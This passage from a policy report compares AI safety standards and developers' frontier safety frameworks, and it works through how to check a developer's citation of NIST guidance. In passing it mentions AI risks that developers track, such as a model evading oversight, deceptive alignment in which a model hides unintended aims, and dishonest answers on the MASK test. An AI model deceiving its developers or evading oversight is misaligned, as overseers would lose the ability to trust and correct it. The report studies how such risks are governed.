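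ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a numerical threshold, so a framework could match it closely without one. The finding on thresholds therefore doesn't show a failure to follow AI standards. The numerical limits come from industries with decades of accident records. An airline regulator can estimate how often an engine fails, but nobody has comparable figures for AI-assisted attacks on power grids.

Two smaller comparisons look at reports and rules instead of frameworks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to three ChemBio reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which of its criteria developers would struggle to meet. The reports came out before STREAM, so their gaps aren't evidence that the companies rejected it. The Stanford researchers compared their 100 transparency indicators with six laws, draft laws and voluntary codes. Bernard reports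 that each of the six covered only 5 to 30 of the indicators. That comparison dates from early 2024, before the final EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53, so the range may be different now.

### Why the texts differ

Part of the explanation is how people agree on the wording. A provision can't pass an ISO/IEC ballot if enough countries oppose it. McCaslin and colleagues took comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and they changed or dropped criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. But they didn't need any reviewer's approval to publish.

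The documents also have very different users. A hospital, a bank and a frontier developer can all adopt ISO/IEC 42001, so a rule about biology questions would be hard to include. STREAM applies to one kind of test in one field. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations. Under the closest provision, control A.6.2.4, organisations define and document how they verify and validate a system, but the control doesn't prescribe a method.

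The texts also differ on confidentiality. Companies worry that reports on internal use would reveal how they train models or how quickly they are progressing. Charnock and colleagues take this concern seriously and suggest publishing summaries, delaying some details and giving the rest to auditors or regulators. They admit that these measures would not protect a company from embarrassment if a regulator disliked what it read, but finding such problems is one purpose of the disclosures.

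Finally, many measurement methods are immature. In AI 800-1, NIST warns that results on one task may not predict results on another, that companies can't always imitate a real attacker safely, and that there are few ways to judge whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. A standards body that required a particular test could commit thousands of organisations to a method that researchers soon abandon.

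### Flexibility or specificity

That last risk is the best argument for flexible guidance, and the researchers' own work contains evidence of it. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting scores on two named benchmarks at least every 90 days, but they note that the most capable models may already be close to the maximum on both. A standard that named those benchmarks might be out of date before a committee approved it.

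Business groups add that one format can't suit every company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised NIST's 2025 outline for "providing relevant information without over-specifying the format", which would let many industries use it. SIIA also has good reason to ask NIST to mark untested practices as "aspirational", because companies can't reliably follow a rule that nobody knows how to carry out. Some critics who want NIST to cover more share part of this concern. The Center for Democracy & Technology, for example, asked for advice on adapting the templates to an organisation's size and resources, according to CADE.

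Researchers argue that reporting is easier to specify than safety. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) weighs broad principles against precise rules for frontier AI and concludes that reporting requirements "should likely be quite specific". Governments have a fairly clear idea of what information they need, and developers already publish model cards. McCaslin and colleagues cite medicine's CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials as a model. They also argue that a clear template could save time for safety teams, who often rush to write their reports before a commercial release.

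Vague wording makes safety claims hard to assess. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a developer claiming that its model "poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation". To assess the claim, a reader would need to know the evaluation's scope, method and scoring criteria, and the raters' qualifications. According to the paper, developers who make such claims typically describe their method vaguely, allow no independent access and use only internal testers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, could reject a paper with these gaps, but it cannot block a system card that a company publishes on its own website.

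Specific rules have limits too. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for putting published test results in a common format, acknowledges that its accuracy check can pass an entry that is true but leaves out something more important. It also doesn't address whether a score is good enough, because that depends on the use and the country. A reporting standard also can't stop a company from being dishonest. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests as a warning about misleading safety claims. Under their criteria, a false result could earn full marks if the company described it in enough detail, so specific reporting needs outside testing as well.

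The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Standards bodies have good reasons not to dictate which test a developer runs or how much risk it may accept, since the science is unsettled and acceptable risk is partly a political question. Those reasons hardly apply to facts about a test the developer has already run. The developer of the example model knows how many tasks it used, which version it tested, whether the filter was on and how many attempts each task got. Publishing these facts wouldn't commit anyone to a method, and would help outsiders learn which methods work.

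A standard could therefore specify what developers report and leave the methods open. NIST's draft template already allows this, because anyone can write a stricter profile of it. Researchers could, for example, turn STREAM's criteria into required subfields under "Evaluation". Private standards are developing similarly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two, the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's AIUC-1, as applying the broad texts of NIST and ISO through more specific provisions. A developer could then keep its ISO records and add the detail a particular kind of test needs, without waiting for every country and industry to agree on it.

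## How far developers cite the guidance, and how to check a citation

Several developers say publicly that they use some of this guidance. The value of such a statement depends on how much of it an outsider can check. The table sorts citations into four grades and illustrates each with an invented sentence about the example model. The grades are unofficial, and another reader might divide the citations differently.

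| Grade | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named only | Mentions the guidance without claiming to use it | "NIST has published draft guidelines on misuse." |
| Said to be used | Claims to use it, but doesn't identify any provisions | "NIST AI 800-1 informed our cyber tests." |
| Mapped to provisions | Connects its own work to particular provisions | "Practice 4.2: six testers worked for 200 hours. Their instructions are attached." |
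| Checked by an outside body | Gets an outsider to assess whether it meets the guidance | "We hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate." |

The last grade isn't always the most informative, because a certificate covers the organisation, whereas the sentence about practice 4.2 gives a customer some idea of how much testing the result of 2 of 40 is based on.

### What the developers cite

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published safety policies by December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but not Mistral or DeepSeek. The grading below covers only OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic, and leaves out system cards. It doesn't show whether the other eight developers cite the guidance, whether Mistral or DeepSeek do, or whether any developer's system cards do.

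OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI still treats its separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On page 2 of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. On page 3, it lists the Frontier Model Forum among the bodies whose feedback it uses in risk assessments "where appropriate". Both statements count as "said to be used", although the second concerns feedback and doesn't identify any Forum publication.

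xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has issued three versions of its framework in less than a year. xAI (2025) mentioned NIST on page 5 of the August version, but only as one of four organisations whose experts helped it identify the critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons. This isn't a citation of NIST's guidance. xAI (2025) added a real citation in the December version, where it claims to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and best practices from the Forum. xAI (2026) kept the first two in June and dropped the Forum.

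Google gives less detail. It describes its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026, p. 2) as informed by "the broader conversation" on such policies. A footnote links to six web pages, one of which lists the Forum's technical reports. This counts as "named only" because Google doesn't connect any of those reports to its framework, though a more generous reader could choose the next grade up.

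Anthropic has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a separate framework for California's SB 53. When Anthropic announced the framework in late 2025, its summary of the contents listed risk categories, capability tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response, but not standards. SB 53 lists standards first among the ten matters a framework must cover, so the framework itself is the place to look for them.

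| Document | NIST | ISO/IEC | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | AI Risk Management Framework: said to be used (p. 2) | 42001: said to be used (p. 2) | Feedback: said to be used (p. 3) | Not mentioned |
| xAI, August 2025, pages 1 to 8 | Only as a source of experts (p. 5) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| xAI, December 2025 | AI Risk Management Framework: said to be used | 42001: said to be used | Best practices: said to be used | Not mentioned |
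| xAI, June 2026 | AI Risk Management Framework: said to be used | 42001: said to be used | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Google, April 2026, pages 1 to 8 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Technical reports: named only (p. 2) | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, certificate | Not applicable | 42001: checked by an outside body | Not applicable | Not applicable |

None of these citations refers to specific provisions. OpenAI and xAI don't give a version or date for either standard, which will matter once NIST finishes revising its framework.

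OpenAI and xAI also cite the most general texts. Neither company mentions NIST's generative AI profile, AI 800-1 or ISO/IEC 42005, which give more specific guidance on what to document about a particular model. (NIST published the AI 300-1 draft after both frameworks came out.) Legal caution may partly explain these omissions. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer that promised in its framework to follow all 94 recommendations in AI 800-1 could break the law by missing any one of them.

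The companies can be precise when they cite texts with more legal weight. On page 16, OpenAI refers to Appendix 2.2 of the EU's Code of Practice to explain when a model counts as similarly safe or safer and so needs no updated report. A reader can look up that appendix and check whether OpenAI applied it correctly, but can't do the same for a phrase like "informed by ISO 42001".

The missing references to Partnership on AI are more surprising, because OpenAI staff were in the working group for the Partnership's 2023 guidance. The reason may be the guidance's age, or that OpenAI's lawyers didn't think of it as a standard. A company that helps write guidance won't necessarily cite it.

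### What changed when SB 53 took effect

xAI's three versions make it possible to see what a citation changed. The December version is dated two days before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI states in it that the framework complies with the law.

xAI's new sentence has one example of each kind of guidance that the law mentions, in the same order: NIST for national standards, ISO/IEC for international ones and the Forum for industry best practices. OpenAI's sentence on page 2 also refers to national and international standards, and the next one mentions "industry best practices". The most likely explanation is that both companies were answering the first item on California's list. That is some evidence that the law led to the citations, but it doesn't show that NIST or ISO changed how either company manages risk.

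xAI does claim a practical effect. It says that it reviews the standards every year and integrates them into its benchmarks and safeguards. Its example is "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus". WMDP is a public set of multiple-choice questions that tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But xAI already used WMDP in August, when it described the test in the same words.

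| Subject | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards cited for managing AI risk | None in the section on overall approach | NIST, ISO/IEC and the Forum | NIST and ISO/IEC |
| Named tests of dangerous knowledge and skills | Four | The same four | None |
| Limit on answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 | The same | No figure |
| Limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test | Fewer than 1 in 2 | The same | No figure |
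| Kinds of information xAI "may publish" | Four | The same four | No list |

The citations were therefore added in December without any change to the tests or the numerical limits. In June, the limits were removed, but the citations of NIST and ISO/IEC stayed. A reader who looked only for the names of standards would have seen an improvement in December and very little change in June.

None of this conflicts with the standards xAI cites, since both let an organisation set its own limits without publishing them. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that answered dishonestly 49% of the time on MASK would have been within xAI's limit.

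California's law did change what xAI wrote. In August, xAI focused on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In December, it adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It also added that, before using a model widely inside the company, it reviews risks such as the model evading oversight.

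The June version also strengthens some commitments. xAI now promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year and treats evaluations as a precondition for public release. It added harmful manipulation as a risk, and a footnote credits the EU's Code of Practice for its four main risk categories. The footnote is better evidence of influence than the sentence about NIST and ISO/IEC, because a reader can compare the Code's categories with xAI's and see what changed from the previous version.

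xAI doesn't explain in the June framework why it removed the Forum. SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes, and lawyers could argue about whether dropping one source of best practices is material. Removing every numerical limit is a much stronger candidate.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Anthropic received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Accreditation means that the board has checked the certifier. Anthropic described itself as one of the first frontier laboratories to get this certificate and hoped it would reassure partners and the public.

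The certificate is good evidence that Schellman found Anthropic's system for managing AI to conform to the standard. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim in Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* that the company's accredited certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The auditor didn't have to decide whether the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy were strict enough, though a reader could take the quoted phrase to mean that an auditor had approved them.

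Anthropic describes the certificate as covering its "AI management system", which doesn't tell a customer which activities the auditors examined. The customer needs the scope printed on the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center, a website for its compliance documents. It should look for:

- the legal entity and the products or activities within the scope
- whether the scope includes training and models that only staff use
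- the issue and expiry dates
- the version of the statement of applicability.

The issue date also matters because ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for certifiers, was published in July 2025. An earlier audit could not have followed the published version.

Readers of OpenAI's framework could easily confuse ISO 27001 certification with ISO 42001 certification. On page 15, OpenAI lists ISO 27001 certification among the ways it checks its security controls. That standard covers information security, such as who can access the model weights. OpenAI claims only that ISO 42001 informed its approach. The company may still hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because a safety framework needn't list every certificate a company has.

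xAI's June framework has a similar trap. xAI bases its information security on NIST 800-171, a standard for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems. A search for "NIST" would find this sentence, but the standard doesn't cover tests of what an AI model can do.

### Google's submission to the G7 process

Some developers also describe their practices under the G7's Hiroshima process. Each company answers the same questions about how it applies the G7's voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes the answers.

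Google links to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework early in its 28-page submission. The opening pages of Google's safety framework don't mention NIST, so anyone who read only those pages would underestimate how much Google refers to outside guidance. The link still counts as "named only" because it doesn't show which of NIST's suggestions Google follows. Companies are easier to compare when they answer the same questions, but each company writes its own answers.

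The submission and the framework also describe different versions of Google's policy. The submission describes separate capability thresholds for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developer didn't intend. The April 2026 framework groups misalignment with the automation of AI research and adds a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels. A reader who combines the NIST link from one text with the thresholds from the other may describe a policy that never existed.

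### Testing two frameworks without looking for citations

A developer can also meet the guidance without citing it. NIST's seven recommendations for transparency reports in AI 800-1 are a convenient test because they are short and list what the public should learn. The table applies them to the latest OpenAI and xAI frameworks. NIST wrote the recommendations for reports on misuse risk, so a system card may fill a gap in a framework. xAI's document has no page numbers, so the entries give section numbers.

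| NIST's recommendation | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Share evaluation methods and results | Methods in outline (pp. 5–6); results go in model reports and system cards (p. 16) | Types of method (2.2); results "will be documented", with no promise to publish them (2) |
| 2. Describe safeguards in each distribution channel | General measures (pp. 11, 14–15), not by channel | Training, instructions and filters; features may differ between mobile apps and business customers (2.3) |
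| 3. Share information about training data that matters for misuse | No | No |
| 4. Explain what companies that build on the model should do | No | No, though they can report problems (3) |
| 5. Explain how the developer assesses risk and makes decisions | Yes, with capability tiers for three of four risks (pp. 5–11) | Yes, but without the tiers or limits (2.1 to 2.3) |
| 6. Publish reports and update them regularly | Considers updating reports on its most capable models every six months (p. 16) | Reviews the framework periodically (1); no schedule for public reports |
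| 7. Consider aligning reports with public commitments | EU Code of Practice (pp. 1–2) | EU Code of Practice (1 and 2.1, footnotes) |

OpenAI does best on the fifth recommendation. On page 11, OpenAI says it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This closely resembles the record of a deployment decision that NIST asks for in AI 800-1, with the conditions as a useful addition. For the example model, one such condition would be that usage logs stop revealing repeated attempts at an attack. OpenAI doesn't mention AI 800-1 anywhere in the framework, so a search for citations would miss this provision, which is one of the framework's best.

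However, the provision isn't evidence that OpenAI took the idea from NIST. OpenAI wrote the framework partly to satisfy the EU's Code of Practice, which is a more likely source.

xAI provides another example. xAI attached a disclosure about training data to its December framework because a different California law, AB 2013, requires one. It says that Grok's training data includes public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and data that xAI generated itself. That partly meets NIST's third recommendation without citing it. The disclosure doesn't explain whether xAI removed dangerous material, such as instructions for making pathogens, which is the information NIST is most interested in.

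Neither framework contains advice for companies that build on the models. A customer connecting one of these models to network-scanning tools would have to look for it in the system card or product documentation.

A system card needs more than a matching heading to pass the same test. For the first recommendation, a card for the example model should give the method and both scores, 12 of 40 and 2 of 40. For the second, it should state whether the filter works in every channel. If the developer also sold the model through a cloud provider without the filter, one general description of safeguards wouldn't be enough.

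*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* takes this approach much further by scoring what companies commit to doing. Scoring commitments requires more judgement than searching for "NIST", but a developer can't score well just by adding a sentence about standards.

### Silence and agreement

A missing citation doesn't prove that a developer ignored the guidance. On page 7, Google considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release adds much risk. In AI 800-1, NIST calls this marginal risk and recommends assessing it. Google also says that a safety case will inform its assessment of any model that reaches a critical capability level. Partnership on AI recommends a safety case for frontier models too, though it wants one for developing the model in the first place. Google mentions neither organisation on that page.

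A developer may also follow guidance in internal records that it has no reason to publish. Most of the 36 documentation items in AI 800-1 can stay internal. If the developer of the example model kept all 36 but never mentioned NIST, outsiders could not tell whether it had followed the guidance. This uncertainty is a reason to ask the developer for evidence.

Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because developers help write the guidance. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it takes part in ISO/IEC's AI committee and NIST's consortium, and helped found the Frontier Model Forum. When OpenAI says that feedback from the Forum informs its risk assessments, some of that feedback may come from work its own staff contributed to.

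It is also unclear whether Google's framework drew on the Forum's advice. Google lists four core components of a safety framework: capability levels that could pose severe risk, ways to detect them, plans for mitigation and, where appropriate, help from outsiders. The first three closely match the Forum's advice of November 2024. But Google is a member of the Forum, which used its members' existing policies as examples, so Google may instead have shaped the advice, or the same people may have worked on both.

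Developers' wording can also match without any common guidance. OpenAI (page 6) and xAI, writing a month later, both say "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept residual risk. The surrounding sentences are nearly the same, as are their passages on smaller evaluations at "appropriate trigger points". OpenAI sets out tiers for cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control, but xAI's framework sets out none, so a reader can't tell which tiers xAI reviews.

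xAI's description of harmful manipulation also matches Google's almost word for word. xAI cites neither company. Shared wording isn't proof of copying, since all three were writing for some of the same rules and might have used similar legal advice. But it does show that a sentence in a framework may not describe a process that the company designed for itself.

OpenAI shares the terms "proxies" and "Transparency Reports" with NIST's draft, AI 800-1, but neither term shows that OpenAI used the draft. OpenAI uses "proxies" for measures that stand in for a dangerous ability, while a proxy model in AI 800-1 is an existing model that helps a developer forecast what a new one will do. OpenAI attributes the term "Transparency Reports" to California's law.

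Better evidence of influence would be a change that appears soon after the guidance, reflects something specific to it, and comes with an explanation from the developer. The evidence would be stronger if the developer hadn't helped write the guidance. xAI came close in December, because it cited the Forum without being a member. But it named no publication, gave only "red-teaming protocols" as an example, and dropped the reference six months later.

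Google's footnote is weaker evidence. One link goes to Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 framework, so someone at Google must have updated the footnote after that. This shows that Google keeps track of what others publish, but not that it changed a test or a threshold as a result.

Anthropic, by contrast, says that much of its SB 53 framework grew out of practices it had followed for years, and that the law made voluntary transparency mandatory. This is plausible, since its safety policy dates from 2023. If so, a citation that first appears in a compliance document may describe an old practice. An earlier version of the policy or a dated internal record would help confirm that the practice is older than the document.

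### Checking one citation from start to finish

Suppose the developer of the example model writes in its system card, "Our cyber red-teaming follows NIST AI 800-1." The card adds that six people attacked the model for 200 hours and that the model solved 2 of 40 tasks with safeguards in place. A customer wants to know how much weight to give the citation.

The first step is to establish which draft of AI 800-1 the developer means. Only the first, from July 2024, recommended that developers rely on independent external experts for red-teaming. The developer's six testers are all employees, so its claim would be hard to defend under that draft but could be true under the second.

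The customer can then compare the card with the relevant provision, practice 4.2:

| What NIST asks the developer to document | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| The risks the exercise addresses | Cyber-attacks, without a threat profile |
| The goal given to the team | Missing |
| The team's composition and expertise | Six people; expertise missing |
| Resources, access and time | 200 hours; level of access missing |
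| Results, including the team's interpretation | The score, without the testers' interpretation |

The card includes only some of the information the practice calls for. The claim may still be true, because the developer may have recorded the rest internally. The customer should ask for the instructions the team received, its members' backgrounds, its level of access and its own summary of the results. If the developer provides the file it kept at the time, the citation counts as "mapped to provisions" rather than "said to be used". If the developer can't produce any of these records, the customer should disregard the citation.

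The developer's previous card would also help. If it described the same six-person exercise without mentioning NIST, the developer may have added the citation without changing the work. If the team grew from two people to six after NIST published its draft, and the developer explained that it had compared its testers with a realistic group of attackers, the guidance probably influenced the work.

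The customer should also find out who has checked the claim. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be some evidence that the developer keeps reliable records, but the auditors wouldn't have assessed the developer against AI 800-1. A statement from an outside evaluator that had read the red team's file would be more useful. The evaluator could confirm that the goal, expertise and access were recorded, and say whether it thought 200 hours was enough.
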